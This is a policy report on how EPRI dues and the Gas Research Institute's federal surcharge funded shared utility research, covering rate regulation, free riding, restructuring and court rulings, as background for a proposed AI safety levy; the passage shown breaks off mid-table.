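# Research Funded Through Utility Rates: EPRI, the Gas Research Institute and the Case for an AI Safety Levy

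## How utility customers came to pay for shared research

For several decades, Americans who bought electricity or gas from a regulated company also paid for some of their industry's research. Two non-profit organisations planned and managed this research. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) took contributions from electric utilities, which recovered the money through customers' bills. The Gas Research Institute (GRI) was funded mainly by a small surcharge on gas moving through interstate pipelines. Both spent part of their money on safety. After competition reached the two industries towards the end of the twentieth century, contributions to EPRI fell sharply, and GRI's surcharge ended in 2004.

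The episode is relevant to whether a similar charge on AI developers could pay for shared safety research, and whether it would last. These developers compete for the same customers and no public body sets their prices, so the answer depends a good deal on which features of the utility business made the older arrangements work.

### How a commission turns costs into prices

Building two sets of wires or pipes down the same street is wasteful, as John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 about London's gas and water companies. Around 1900, rival electric firms in New York strung duplicate networks over lower Manhattan, and most of them soon went bankrupt or sold out to a single company. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (Lazar, 2016) uses both cases to explain natural monopoly, a business in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several firms could. Such a firm could also charge far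 more than its costs, because its customers have no other supplier.

The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026) describes how American states deal with this. The state lets a private utility operate as a monopoly in its territory, and in return the utility accepts oversight by a state commission, including a limit on its profits. About three-quarters of the population gets its power from these investor-owned utilities. Most other people buy from city-owned utilities or customer-owned co-operatives, which generally answer to local governments or elected boards instead. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates what crosses state lines, chiefly gas pipelines and wholesale electricity.

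To set prices, a commission first works out how much money the utility needs in a year. Lazar gives the basic formula:

revenue requirement = (rate base × rate of return) + operating expenses

The rate base is the utility's long-lived investment, such as power plants, poles and pipes, less depreciation. Investors earn a return on it. Operating expenses are fuel, wages, taxes and other recurring costs, which customers repay with no profit added. The commission then divides the total among households, shops and factories according to how much each group buys and what it costs to serve.

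A utility with a rate base of $1 billion, an allowed return of 10 per cent and operating expenses of $400 million has a revenue requirement of $500 million. If it joins a research institute with dues of $2 million a year, and the commission accepts the dues as an operating expense, the requirement rises to $502 million. Customers pay 0.4 per cent more and investors still get their $100 million. If the commission refuses, the $2 million comes out of the investors' return. Permission to include an expense in customers' prices is called cost recovery, and the customers who pay those prices are called ratepayers.

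A utility could earn more for its shareholders by building a research facility than by paying dues for shared research. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony to Congress from its audit office, notes that utilities used to earn a fixed return on research projects that commissions allowed into the rate base. In its example, a $2 million test facility would bring investors $200,000 in its first year. When dues were treated as an expense and recovered from customers, shareholders didn't bear the cost, but they earned no return.

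Regulators did not automatically let utilities recover research spending through rates. The Kansas Corporation Commission's *How Rates Are Set* allows only "reasonable and prudent" operating expenses, and regulators can be stricter than that phrase suggests. In 1984 FERC ruled against a pipeline company that had spent about $12.7 million on three gas supply ventures it later abandoned: a coal gasification plant, an Iranian export project and a route for Alaskan gas. According to the *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development* (1985), FERC conceded that the company had acted prudently during a severe gas shortage, but refused recovery because the ventures had never got beyond speculation and customers could not reasonably expect to benefit. The loss stayed with the shareholders, though the company was appealing. These were exploratory supply projects rather than laboratory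 research, but a utility considering uncertain research would have seen the risk and sought approval in advance.

For large electric utilities, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform System of Accounts Prescribed for Public Utilities and Licensees* (2020) defines research spending to include payments made through a research institute or industry association. This definition determines how a company books the money, but it does not require any commission to let the company pass the cost on to customers.

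### Why firms underfund research that everyone can use

A better method of inspecting transformers helps every company that owns them, whoever paid to develop it. The National Academies' *The Persistent Underinvestment in Electric Power Innovation* draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a firm acting alone cannot collect the full benefit of its discoveries, because much of that benefit goes to others. The firm therefore spends less on research than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

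To illustrate the incentives, suppose ten firms could use the results of a project that costs 10. The results are worth 2 to each firm, or 20 in total, and the firms that pay split the cost equally.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (no project) | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
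| 9 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | – |

No firm will pay for the project by itself, since it would lose 8. If all ten pay, each gains 1. But a firm that drops out while the other nine still pay gains 2 instead of 1. Benefiting from shared research without paying for it is called free riding.

The table also shows that a voluntary pool can survive some free riding. The project would still be worth paying for if only six or seven firms contributed. But each departure raises the bill for those who remain. With five payers, the firms only break even, and with four they would do better to stop. The first defector is therefore less of a danger to the pool than the chance that other members will follow its example.

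Competition makes the problem worse. If two of the ten firms sell to the same customers, the one that pays for research has higher costs and may lose business to the one that doesn't. By 1996, some research managers at utilities, along with state and EPRI officials, were suggesting a compulsory national charge. According to GAO, the charge was meant to keep companies that did not fund research from gaining a competitive advantage over those that did.

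### Why monopolies were willing to pool

Regulated utilities had much less cause to worry that shared research would help their competitors. The National Academies point out that EPRI's members traditionally had exclusive territories. A utility in Georgia lost no customers when one in Ohio learned to run its boilers better, so neither had much reason to keep a good idea secret. Firms that do not compete also face fewer antitrust problems when they co-operate. And where commissions let utilities recover EPRI's costs through rates, utilities could promise money for years ahead, which long research projects need.

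Cost recovery also changes who gains in the payoff table. If a commission allows the expense, ratepayers bear the cost of 1. If the research then saves money, the commission will eventually set prices from the lower costs, and ratepayers will receive most of the benefit of 2. A manager who quits the pool mostly saves the customers' money, because the company keeps the saving only until its next rate case, when the commission reviews its expenses again. Shareholders therefore have only a small incentive to free ride.

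The same reasoning predicts that utilities would have little interest in research in general, and they spent little on it. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, a 1998 article by M. Granger Morgan and Susan Tierney in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that electric companies had in recent years spent as little as 0.2 per cent of net sales on research, compared with 8 to 10 per cent in pharmaceuticals, telecommunications and computing. Part of the gap arose because equipment manufacturers developed much of what utilities bought. But according to the article, the industry created EPRI only after a major blackout had raised the threat that Congress would mandate research. Territories and cost recovery explain why utilities tolerated pooling research and why the arrangement lasted, but they do not show that utilities would have started it unprompted.

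Free riding also persisted. In the mid-1980s EPRI's members produced nearly 70 per cent of the electricity that American utilities supplied, according to the *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development*. The utilities that produced the rest did not belong to EPRI but could buy improved equipment from the same manufacturers. EPRI's membership was large enough to fund the research without them.

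### Dues, surcharges and taxes

An industry can collect money for shared research in three broad ways, and they differ mainly in who is able to refuse.

When a research body is funded by voluntary dues, each utility decides whether to join, and its state commission decides whether the utility can recover the dues from customers through rates. The research body therefore depends on many separate decisions, any of which can be reversed the next year.

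EPRI plans and manages research on generating, delivering and using power. Its members fund it, originally in proportion to their electricity sales. It has grown since the 1980s, and EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*, a trade-press profile, reports that its members account for about 90 per cent of American electric utility revenue and that it has other members in more than 38 countries. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 show revenue of $509.6 million. EPRI began as a pool of general dues, but membership now brings in less ($244.4 million) than supplemental funding ($261.8 million), which includes payments for particular projects and $67.3 million in government contracts and grants.

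With a regulator-approved surcharge, one regulator decides for a whole group of companies. The research organisation submits its programme and budget, the regulator approves them, and the companies add a small separate charge to their regulated prices. FERC's rule for gas research is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Limited Rate Changes*. It lets a research organisation file one application, with a five-year plan, on behalf of all the companies supporting it. FERC's approval of the programme counts as approval of every company's contribution. Unlike the pipeline with the abandoned ventures, a company that contributes under such an approval knows before it spends the money that it can recover it from customers.

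Legally, though, the surcharge was still a set of company contributions. The *Committee on Research and Development* (1980) described GRI's applications as, in effect, joint requests by its member pipelines for advance approval of what they would pay. Pipelines chose to belong to GRI, but customers paying a pipeline's full regulated rate could not opt out of the research charge.

GRI used this method from 1978. The gas industry had set up GRI as a non-profit in 1976, and by 1985 it had 223 members, including 31 interstate pipeline companies, and more than 300 active projects. It studied new sources of gas, more efficient ways of using gas, better service and some fundamental science. For 1985, FERC approved a budget of $132.7 million and a charge of 1.25 cents per thousand cubic feet of gas. In 2000, GRI combined with the Institute of Gas Technology to form the Gas Technology Institute, now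 GTI Energy.

A tax has to be passed by a legislature. It can bind every firm that the law names, members or not, so it reduces free riding more than dues or a surcharge on members' sales. But the industry loses control of the money. Taxes ordinarily go into the government's general budget, where research competes with everything else each year, and Morgan and Tierney thought this made steady support for long-term energy research very hard to get. A legislature can reserve the proceeds for a stated purpose, which makes the charge a levy, and it can also keep the money out of the budget. Morgan and Tierney proposed a law requiring all suppliers and carriers of electricity and gas to fund basic research, mostly through bodies such as EPRI and GRI, without the money passing through the Treasury.

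### What restructuring changed

All of this assumed that utilities would remain monopolies. Congress began letting other companies generate electricity in the late 1970s and pushed competition further in 1992. Natural gas had already been through a similar change. This change is called restructuring, in which competition among suppliers replaces regulated monopoly supply while the network of wires or pipes stays regulated. People often call it deregulation, but Morgan and Tierney warned against that word in Issues in Science and Technology because, in their view, regulated markets were replacing regulated monopolies, and both had plenty of rules.

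Competition affected pooled research mainly by changing how suppliers got paid. A monopoly that joined EPRI could ask its commission to add the dues to its prices. A power producer in a competitive market gets the market price whether or not it pays dues, so a rival that pays none has lower costs. Neighbouring companies also became possible competitors, which gave them a reason to keep useful results to themselves. Research managers told GAO that they now judged projects by whether they would soon help the company cut its rates, and many utilities were moving money from collaborative to proprietary work.

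Customers who switched supplier still received electricity over the local utility's network, at a price that a regulator approved and that could include the cost of public programmes. If a research charge were added to the price of using the network, they would pay it whichever supplier they chose.

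## EPRI: voluntary dues recovered through state-approved rates

In the early 1970s, two senators proposed taxing every kilowatt-hour of electricity to fund a federal research agency. The electric industry set up EPRI largely to prevent this.

### The tax the industry wanted to avoid

A transmission failure near Ontario on the evening of 9 November 1965 left 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada without power, some for as long as 13 hours. *An Enduring Mission* (2022), EPRI Journal's article for the institute's fiftieth anniversary, calls the blackout a key step towards EPRI's creation.

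The utilities already had a small research body, the Electric Research Council, which they had formed after the chairman of the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, pressed them in 1963 to organise their research. It worked through part-time committees, and according to EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) its studies cost $7 million to $10 million a year. In the early 1970s the council estimated that the industry needed $30 billion of research over the next three decades, or about $1 billion a year, including possible government money. The council was spending about a hundredth of that annual amount.

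Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings doubted that the utilities would ever close this gap themselves. Their proposed tax would have gone into a trust fund for the new federal agency.

Shearon Harris, president of the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association for investor-owned utilities, went to the regulators first. In late 1971 the national association of state utility commissioners passed a resolution endorsing an industry-run programme and preparing the way for utilities to recover its cost from customers. In March 1972 Harris and Charles Luce, the head of Consolidated Edison in New York, took the counter-offer to Magnuson's committee. The senators still thought the job was too big for the industry, but they agreed to wait a year. Harris promised to come back and support the tax if the utilities failed.

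Chauncey Starr, EPRI's first president, took office on 1 January 1973, after this bargain. He had been dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had earlier built up a large nuclear research company. At Senate hearings in early 1973 he was EPRI's only employee, and some people thought the whole thing was a sham.

Harris's recollections are the best evidence of how much the threat mattered. He found that very few utility executives saw the value of co-ordinated long-term research. They wanted to know how quickly a million dollars would produce something their customers would appreciate. He told them they had a year, and that if they used it, the industry would manage the research itself. The EPRI Journal published this account to celebrate the institute's first five years, so it had good reason to stress the industry's foresight, but it still called the proposed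 law a "powerful catalyst".

The utilities did need the research, because their systems were becoming more complex and equipment manufacturers were unwilling to make investments that might take 30 years to pay off. But this need was not new. Two engineers had begun arguing for a joint research organisation in 1954, and by the late 1960s voluntary effort had produced at most $10 million a year for research. By 1978 EPRI's budget was about $220 million. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase, and the timing suggests that the threat of a tax explains much of the rest.

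However, the companies that gave in to the threat had little to lose. Customers would have paid the federal tax through their bills, and after the commissioners' resolution they would probably pay EPRI's dues the same way. By choosing EPRI, a utility mainly gained a say in how the money was spent. It is hard to tell from this case whether the same threat would have persuaded companies that had to pay the dues out of their own profits.

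### How the money moved in EPRI's first two decades

EPRI's board set each member's dues by a formula. *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development* (National Academies Press), which draws on 1997 interviews with EPRI managers, lists the formula's inputs as the company's number of customers, the power it generated and its revenue. Members got access to all of EPRI's results and could send staff to sit on its committees.

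In 1977 three members of EPRI's board reviewed the institute's work and warned against utilities paying less than the formula required or dropping out. William Gould of Southern California Edison, who led the review, did not expect many to leave. But he noted that some utilities could not join because their charters, governing bodies or state regulators prevented it.

The commissioners' 1971 resolution helped utilities recover their dues, but it did not bind any state commission. EPRI tried to maintain close ties with regulators through its Advisory Council. Seven of the council's 25 members were state commissioners, whom their national association appointed to represent ratepayers (EPRI 1981). They could comment on whether the research served the public, but the council had no power over the budget.

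EPRI's members chose the research collectively. Once a year the board met with a committee of senior technical people from the utilities, and together they set the total budget and divided it among broad fields such as generation, transmission and the environment. Specialist committees and EPRI's staff then proposed projects in each field, which the board generally approved. If a field received less than requested, the staff ranked its projects and dropped the lowest. By 1981 about 450 industry representatives sat on these committees. A utility could argue against a project in committee, but its dues still helped pay for it.

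EPRI then hired other organisations to do most of the work. In 1978 it had a staff of nearly 420 and was supporting more than 900 projects. Contracting out let it use existing laboratories and change direction without closing facilities of its own. It also gave the results to companies that might turn them into products. EPRI's engineers checked each contractor's progress against agreed milestones and could cancel the contract if the work fell behind.

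Members received all of EPRI's research results, and its policy in 1981 was to give technical information to the public on request. A utility that paid no dues could therefore learn a good deal from research that others had funded.

By the end of 1981 EPRI had 650 sponsors, which together had about 70 per cent of the country's generating capacity, and expected $270 million in support for 1982. At its peak, according to the National Academies Press, its members had about 90 per cent of capacity.

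EPRI moved away from long-term research even though it had a single fee and a growing budget. Starr had planned a small number of large, long-range projects, but the members started bringing him their immediate problems, including the equipment for cleaning chimney gases, on which they had already spent $400 million with poor results. EPRI's 1981 paper describes a major shift from longer-term research towards nearer-term technical issues. Competition later added to this pressure, but the utilities were already pushing for quick results while they were still monopolies.

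### From one fee to a menu

In the 1990s EPRI stopped selling its research as a single package and let each member choose what to fund. Members had become wary of paying for improvements that might help their new rivals, and contributions were falling.

By 1997 the managers were calling this "cafeteria style" funding. The board still approved a list of projects, but only in principle. A project went ahead if enough companies bought a share of it, and the price of a share depended on how many joined and sometimes on their size. A single company could pay for a whole project. A company that bought nothing had no access to the results. Only about a tenth of the members still supported all or most of the programme.

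The change solved some problems. In the 1980s EPRI had worried that in some fields only about 10 per cent of its results came into wide use within three to five years. Utilities that had chosen and paid for a project were much more likely to use its results. EPRI also began to promise them results at a fixed price and by a fixed date, which reduced their risk of paying for nothing.

Withholding results also makes free riding less attractive. In the earlier example of ten firms, one that dropped out while the other nine paid gained 2 instead of 1, because it could still use the results. When only payers see the results, a firm that drops out gets nothing, so it does better to pay. But a firm that values the results at 0.5 will not pay 1 for them, so it goes without, even though sending it a copy would cost almost nothing and harm nobody.

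This only works if a firm can tell in advance what the research is worth to it. Suppose the project has one chance in ten of succeeding, and success would be worth 20 to each firm. The average value is still 2 per firm. A board that funds hundreds of projects can reasonably back it, because a few successes will make up for the failures. A department head who can afford five projects will probably choose five that are likely to work. Research that mainly benefits people outside the company has a similar problem, since those people don't choose from the menu.

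EPRI's managers knew about the first of these problems and told their interviewer that members would not buy certain long-term or risky projects. EPRI therefore set aside about 12 per cent of its budget for strategic research. Half of that went to a separate unit for long-range or speculative work, and half to the ordinary business units. If the strategic unit showed that an idea could work in practice, a business unit took it over, but only if it could find members to pay for the next stage.

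The current system is similar. EPRI's *Distribution Area Quick Reference*, a guide for members interested in local power networks, explains that EPRI publishes a portfolio of programmes each June and that companies buy whole programmes or individual projects for the following year. The price of the distribution programmes depends on how much electricity the utility delivered the previous year.

EPRI then splits each dollar a member spends on the annual portfolio three ways. Twelve cents go to longer-term, riskier research under the name Technology Innovation, which EPRI directs on the advice of senior managers from member companies. Another 25 cents go into an account that the member can spend on supplemental projects, which deal with narrower problems and may have only one sponsor. The remaining 63 cents fund the programmes the member picked. The member therefore directs 88 cents of each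 dollar, within EPRI's rules.

A company that funds an EPRI project gets a licence to use that year's results internally, and others can usually buy them. Technology Innovation results go to every member that pays for at least one research programme that year. This is much less open than the 1981 policy, although EPRI still describes its purpose as research for the public benefit.

### A Kentucky co-operative explains its dues

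A recent rate case in Kentucky shows what a state commission sees of this arrangement. East Kentucky Power Cooperative generates electricity for sixteen local cooperatives, which supply more than 570,000 homes, farms and businesses. In August 2025 it applied to raise its rates by about $80 million a year. The commission based its review on the cooperative's costs in 2023, the "test year".

The commission's staff asked detailed questions about research. They wanted to know how each research organisation set its fees, how much of that organisation's revenue came from East Kentucky Power, what research it did and what the co-operative expected to gain. In reply, East Kentucky Power Cooperative's *Responses to Staff's First Information Request* (2025) gave its payments to EPRI:

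| Year | Paid to EPRI |
|---|---:|
| 2020 | $552,681 |
| 2021 | $554,006 |
| 2022 | $516,657 |
| 2023 (test year) | $535,112 |

The 2023 payment came to about 94 cents for each customer of the sixteen local co-operatives. It was 0.115 per cent of EPRI's revenue and about 0.05 per cent of the $1.13 billion a year that East Kentucky Power was due to collect under the new prices.

The co-operative also filed the price list that EPRI (2025) had prepared for it. East Kentucky Power was in the last year of a three-year commitment to spend at least $250,000 on non-nuclear research. The list runs to well over a hundred items, and these are a few of them:

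| Item | Posted price | Price to East Kentucky Power |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solar generation programme | $43,306 | $36,810 |
| Cyber security for power plants | $43,306 | $36,810 |
| Overhead transmission, full programme | $191,556 | $162,822 |
| Live working (work on energised lines) only | $17,815 | $15,142 |
| Safety interest group for transmission and substations (supplemental) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
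| Pilots of circuit breakers without the gas SF6 (supplemental) | $462,000 | $462,000 |

Most of the generation programmes have the same price as the first two rows. EPRI marked several others "Funded" instead of giving a price, apparently because the co-operative had already bought them. These include programmes on boilers, power plant piping, water treatment and the handling of ash and other by-products, a sensible selection for a company with more than half of its non-nuclear, non-hydro capacity in coal. The list is consistent with East Kentucky Power's statement to the commission that its departments choose programmes according to their own needs.

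The programmes on cyber security and on air quality and health still had prices next to them. The co-operative may have covered those subjects in some other way, but this does show that safety and health research is optional under this system, so a utility can buy the boiler programme without the one on working safely with live wires.

East Kentucky Power tried to get EPRI's 2023 prices but could not, so it sent the commission the 2025 price list instead. The staff therefore could not use the list to match the 2023 total of $535,112 to particular programmes at that year's prices.

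Much of the evidence about benefits came from EPRI, which was selling the research. The filing included EPRI's descriptions of its own programmes, such as *Program 1*, which covers a power-quality programme with estimated funding of $2.5 million for 2025. In it, EPRI wrote that utilities had reported saving millions of dollars by spotting equipment that was about to fail. If that is right, a share of the programme is a bargain, but EPRI gave no calculation that the commission's staff could have checked. East Kentucky Power added its own statements about the value it received.

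The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026), issued in April, allowed most of the increase but removed $659,637 of membership dues from the costs charged to customers. The dues had gone to EEI, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association and three groups connected with coal and river transport. The state attorney general and the steel company Nucor had objected to them because the organisations lobby. East Kentucky Power argued that only 10 per cent of the rural co-operative association's dues were unrecoverable. The commission replied that this was an estimate and that the company had not shown what the rest of the money paid for.

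EPRI was not among the five organisations, most likely because the objectors were looking for lobbying and public relations. The size of its dues does not explain it, since the amounts at stake were similar. The commission left EPRI's payments alone, without praising EPRI or examining the value of its research in its ruling on dues. A cost left alone in a rate case normally stays in customers' prices.

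Kentucky had already refused, in 2021, to let Kentucky Utilities recover its EEI dues, and Utility Dive reported that environmental and consumer groups wanted federal regulators to take a similar position. EPRI is better placed than a trade association to withstand such scrutiny, partly because of its early decisions. It took over research projects from EEI but became a separate organisation. Its bylaws kept it out of utilities' business and financial affairs, and it adopted a policy of not testifying for either side in regulatory disputes. It still does not supply expert witnesses for court cases. If EEI had kept the research in-house, utilities would now have to prove to commissions like Kentucky's that none of the research money paid for lobbying.

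### EPRI's income now

EPRI is larger than it was in the 1980s if one counts dollars, but probably not if one allows for inflation.

| Year | Annual funding |
|---|---:|
| Late 1960s (Electric Research Council) | $7–10 million |
| 1978 | about $220 million |
| 1982 | $270 million |
| 2023 | about $464 million |
| 2025 | $510 million |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the early ones are budgets and the last two are total revenue, including government contracts. But consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982, so that year's $270 million would be worth over $800 million today. EPRI also now draws on a much wider membership. In 2022 its president said it worked with 450 energy companies in 45 countries, whereas its 650 sponsors in 1981 were mostly American utilities, many of them small.

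If EPRI sets aside 12 per cent of its $244.4 million in membership revenue for Technology Innovation, it has about $29 million a year, just under 6 per cent of its total revenue, for research that no member has to choose. In 1997 the managers described the reserve as 12 per cent of the whole budget, so EPRI now seems to apply the same percentage to a smaller part of its income.

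## The Gas Research Institute: a federal surcharge and its legal limits

EPRI's income depends on hundreds of companies deciding to pay. GRI needed approval once a year from one federal agency, FERC, and its member pipelines then added the research charge to their customers' rates. This made GRI's funding more secure, but it gave objectors one agency's approval to challenge. Between 1981 and 1991, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on three challenges to GRI's research. It upheld FERC's power to approve the charge, but the last two rulings limited the kinds of research that gas customers had to fund.

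### From shortage to surcharge

The electric utilities founded EPRI under the threat of a tax. The gas industry had an incentive to organise, because its regulator was offering a way to recover the cost of research from customers.

In the late 1960s, US demand for gas began to exceed supply, and during the 1970s pipelines cut deliveries to some customers. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), a proposed rule that includes a history of GRI, explains that the agency saw no concentrated research effort to relieve the shortage and found it hard to judge research projects one at a time. In 1977 the Federal Power Commission therefore offered to approve whole research programmes in advance if they came from an organisation with broad industry support.

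The industry had incorporated GRI in Illinois in July 1976, while the commission was still working on this rule. Until then, gas companies had pooled research through their trade association, the American Gas Association, which began its first project in 1923 and had about 90 under way by 1976. GRI took over this work and, like EPRI, planned research and paid laboratories, universities and others to do it. By March 1979 it had 190 members: 28 interstate pipelines, 136 local distribution companies, 24 municipal utilities and two associates. These figures come from *Public Utilities Commission of the State of Colorado v. FERC* (1981), the first of the three rulings, written by Judge Van Pelt.

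Gas producers later gained influence over GRI. Crow's Oil & Gas Journal column *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (1992) reported that producers held a third of the board seats and that some pipeline companies might resent GRI's growing interest in gas production. At FERC's urging, GRI also had an Advisory Council to bring in scientific, engineering, economic, consumer and environmental views. Under a 1998 settlement, gas consumers and public-interest representatives were to have a third of the board, according to a filing quoted in FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004). The settlement also set an end date for the surcharge.

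FERC approved GRI's first programme in 1978, in Opinion No. 11. It wanted to spread the cost "as evenly as possible and over the broadest possible base" of gas services. FERC thought consumers should pay for the research because they would benefit from it, and that producers, pipelines and distributors should pay too because they had a stake in the results.

The surcharge put only the first half of this principle into practice, because the pipeline companies helped choose the research but their customers paid for it. In *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit later described the pipelines as simply conduits for money passing from customers to GRI. FERC also rejected proposals to make pipeline shareholders contribute.

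### How FERC approved a budget

The 1988 budget is a good example of the yearly cycle because it ended up in court, and Judge Silberman (1989) described the steps in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*.

In the summer of 1987, GRI applied to spend $175 million in 1988 and to charge 1.59 cents per thousand cubic feet of gas. It attached a five-year research plan. FERC's rules required evidence that the research had a fair chance of helping ratepayers fairly soon, and that the results would help the sponsoring companies and their customers.

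FERC asked its staff to review the application and invited public comments. The staff recommended a charge of 1.51 cents. They wanted GRI to drop a climate prediction model and a project at the Siljan Crater, and to test new technologies in no more than ten units each. They also wanted manufacturers to pay half the cost of those field tests.

The Process Gas Consumers Group, which represents industrial gas users, also pressed for this kind of co-funding and wanted GRI to rely more on royalties from successful inventions. The group argued that FERC lacked the expertise to judge individual projects, so FERC needed rules that would push GRI towards the most promising ones. Co-funding might do this because a manufacturer has good reason not to pay for half the tests of a new furnace if it doubts the furnace will sell.

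FERC approved the lower charge of 1.51 cents, about 5 per cent less than GRI had requested. It dropped the two projects and largely accepted the limit on field tests. It did not require co-funding, but told GRI to do better in future. The industrial users asked FERC to reconsider and, when it refused, went to court.

FERC also approved the five-year plan, on condition that the surcharge did not rise above its 1988 level. Its approval of the later years was tentative, and it could reopen any part of the plan when GRI submitted its next budget, so GRI had only one year of approved funding.

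FERC usually decided on GRI's budgets without a hearing, which made it difficult for outsiders to check the evidence. GRI estimated the benefits of its own research. In 1989 industrial users asked for the documents behind its estimates, and FERC refused. In a second case named *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Wald (1991) found the refusal lawful because, without a hearing, FERC could decide whether to make GRI share the documents.

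### Why one approval covered every member pipeline

A pipeline normally has to file any price change with FERC, which can then examine whether the new price is "just and reasonable". GRI had 29 interstate pipeline members by the time of the first court case. Without a special rule, FERC might have received 29 applications to recover the cost of the same research and reached different conclusions about them. Under the 1977 rule, GRI filed a single application instead. FERC's approval covered every member, so none had to defend the research again in its own rate case.

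The rule allowed pipelines to recover the money but did not require them to join GRI, and only members had to pay. Under the original system, each member owed GRI a fixed share of the year's costs, even if it collected less from its customers. This was not much of a burden while pipelines charged their full regulated rates, because they added the surcharge on top. It became a burden when competition forced them to offer discounts, and a pipeline that no longer wanted to pay could resign.

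FERC told pipelines to record the surcharge as revenue and the amount they owed GRI as an expense. The two entries cancelled out, so the pipeline made no profit on the charge. GRI members did not add the charge when they delivered gas to another member. Otherwise, gas that crossed several pipelines on its way to a city would have been charged several times.

### What customers paid

The charge rose more than twelvefold in ten years but stayed small for a household. The court put an average household's use at 125 thousand cubic feet of gas a year for heating, cooling and hot water.

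| Year | Charge per thousand cubic feet | Yearly cost to the household |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1978 | 0.12 cents | $0.15 |
| 1980 | 0.48 cents | $0.60 |
| 1988 | 1.51 cents | $1.89 |

Few households would have noticed a charge of $1.89 a year or hired a lawyer to contest it. A factory that used 8,000 times as much gas would have paid $15,100. This helps explain why industrial users raised so many of the objections, although they also worried that GRI's research would make gas more expensive.

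The charge was still 1.51 cents in 1992, when Crow reported that it would support a budget of $200 million. If all of that money came from the surcharge, pipelines must have collected it on about 13.2 trillion cubic feet of gas:

$200 million ÷ $0.0151 per thousand cubic feet = 13.2 billion thousand cubic feet

The same calculation for GRI's 1988 request, $175 million at 1.59 cents, gives about 11 trillion cubic feet. GRI's budget could grow without a higher rate if the charge applied to more gas. The charge did not apply to all gas. GRI estimated in 1989 that the pipeline system was carrying about 17 quadrillion British thermal units, or roughly 16.5 trillion cubic feet. The years do not match exactly, but the surcharge seems to have applied to between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gas in the system.

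### 1981: the court upholds the programme

Colorado's utility commission brought the first challenge after FERC approved GRI's programme for 1980, but New York's commission supported FERC.

Colorado argued that FERC had no power to rule on GRI's application, because GRI neither sold gas nor transported it between states. Van Pelt rejected this as an objection about form. FERC was setting the prices of 29 pipelines it undoubtedly regulated, and was merely doing so with less paperwork. The Supreme Court had already let the agency set gas prices for whole regions at once instead of company by company.

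Colorado also objected to 26 areas of research that had little to do with moving or selling gas, including furnaces, heat pumps, solar equipment, hydrogen and fuel cells. It pointed out that pipelines would never use most of these in their regulated business. The court replied that FERC could consider activities outside its control when it set prices within its control. Better furnaces would save gas, which would leave more for everyone and help to keep prices down.

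The same court had recently stopped FERC from making gas customers finance a plant that would turn coal into gas. The plant would originally have cost more than $1 billion, and even after its backers scaled it down, customers would have guaranteed its debts whatever happened. Van Pelt distinguished GRI's programme from that project because GRI was not building any commercial plants, it spread its money over many kinds of research, and FERC did not supervise the work closely.

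This gave GRI fairly broad latitude, but the court had based its reasoning on the gas shortage. All the disputed research aimed to conserve gas or find substitutes for it, and Colorado had not argued that customers would not benefit. The ruling left open what would happen if gas became plentiful and GRI began trying to sell more of it.

### 1989: the people who pay must benefit

By 1987 this had happened. Congress had begun lifting price controls on gas at the well in 1978, and supplies were now abundant. GRI planned to spend over $82 million of its 1988 budget on end-use research, which studies equipment that burns gas. Nearly $50 million of the programme was for homes and businesses in markets where gas was not yet the usual fuel.

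The industrial users argued that this research could hurt existing customers. If GRI helped electrically heated homes switch to gas, demand would rise and so would the price of gas. They were especially worried about uses that require a gaseous fuel. A factory that can easily go back to oil will do so if gas gets too expensive, which limits what gas suppliers can charge. Customers whose equipment only works on gas do not impose the same limit.

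FERC replied that a bigger market would spread the fixed cost of the pipelines over more gas. Silberman was not convinced. In an earlier case, the court had found that gas made up 85 per cent of the average customer's bill and transport 15 per cent. On those figures, a 10 per cent rise in the price of gas would add 8.5 per cent to the bill, and transport costs would have to fall by more than half to offset that.

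The court therefore told FERC to ask whether successful research would, on balance, benefit "existing classes of ratepayers", the groups of customers who were paying for it. FERC could count the savings of a household that replaced its old gas furnace with a better one, but not those of a household that switched from electricity to gas because of the research. It had to weigh the benefits against the cost of the research and any likely rise in gas prices.

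Silberman imagined a costly project that would let half of all homes using electricity switch efficiently to gas. The project might be good for the country, but he thought charging existing gas customers for it would be unfair. He compared charging them to "taxing the Colonies to support the occupying British army".

The test was lenient in some ways. FERC had to make only a "common-sense assessment" of whether the research's aims served the people paying for it. It did not have to organise scientific peer review or calculate the costs and benefits of every project. Current customers could pay for some research that would mainly help future ones. Wald later explained that the research had to benefit a class of customers, such as households, but could meet this requirement even if many of them never bought the new equipment.

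Under the test, FERC also assumed that the research would succeed. It did not have to reduce the expected benefits to account for possible failure, so a risky project could pass as easily as a safe one. This was an advantage over EPRI's later menu, where members avoided long-term and risky projects. A regulator who considers only whether success would help customers can approve research that few companies would choose for themselves.

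### 1991: three classes of research

The court sent the 1988 budget back to FERC, which considered it together with the 1989 budget and approved both. GRI supplied most of the analysis. It divided end-use research into three classes, and FERC adopted them.

| Class | Examples | Who would save money | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improvements to equipment that gas customers already use | Home appliances, industrial heating systems | Existing classes of customers | Upheld |
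| 2. New equipment that existing customers could add | Gas cooling for a home with gas heating | Mostly existing classes | Upheld, except industrial refrigeration |
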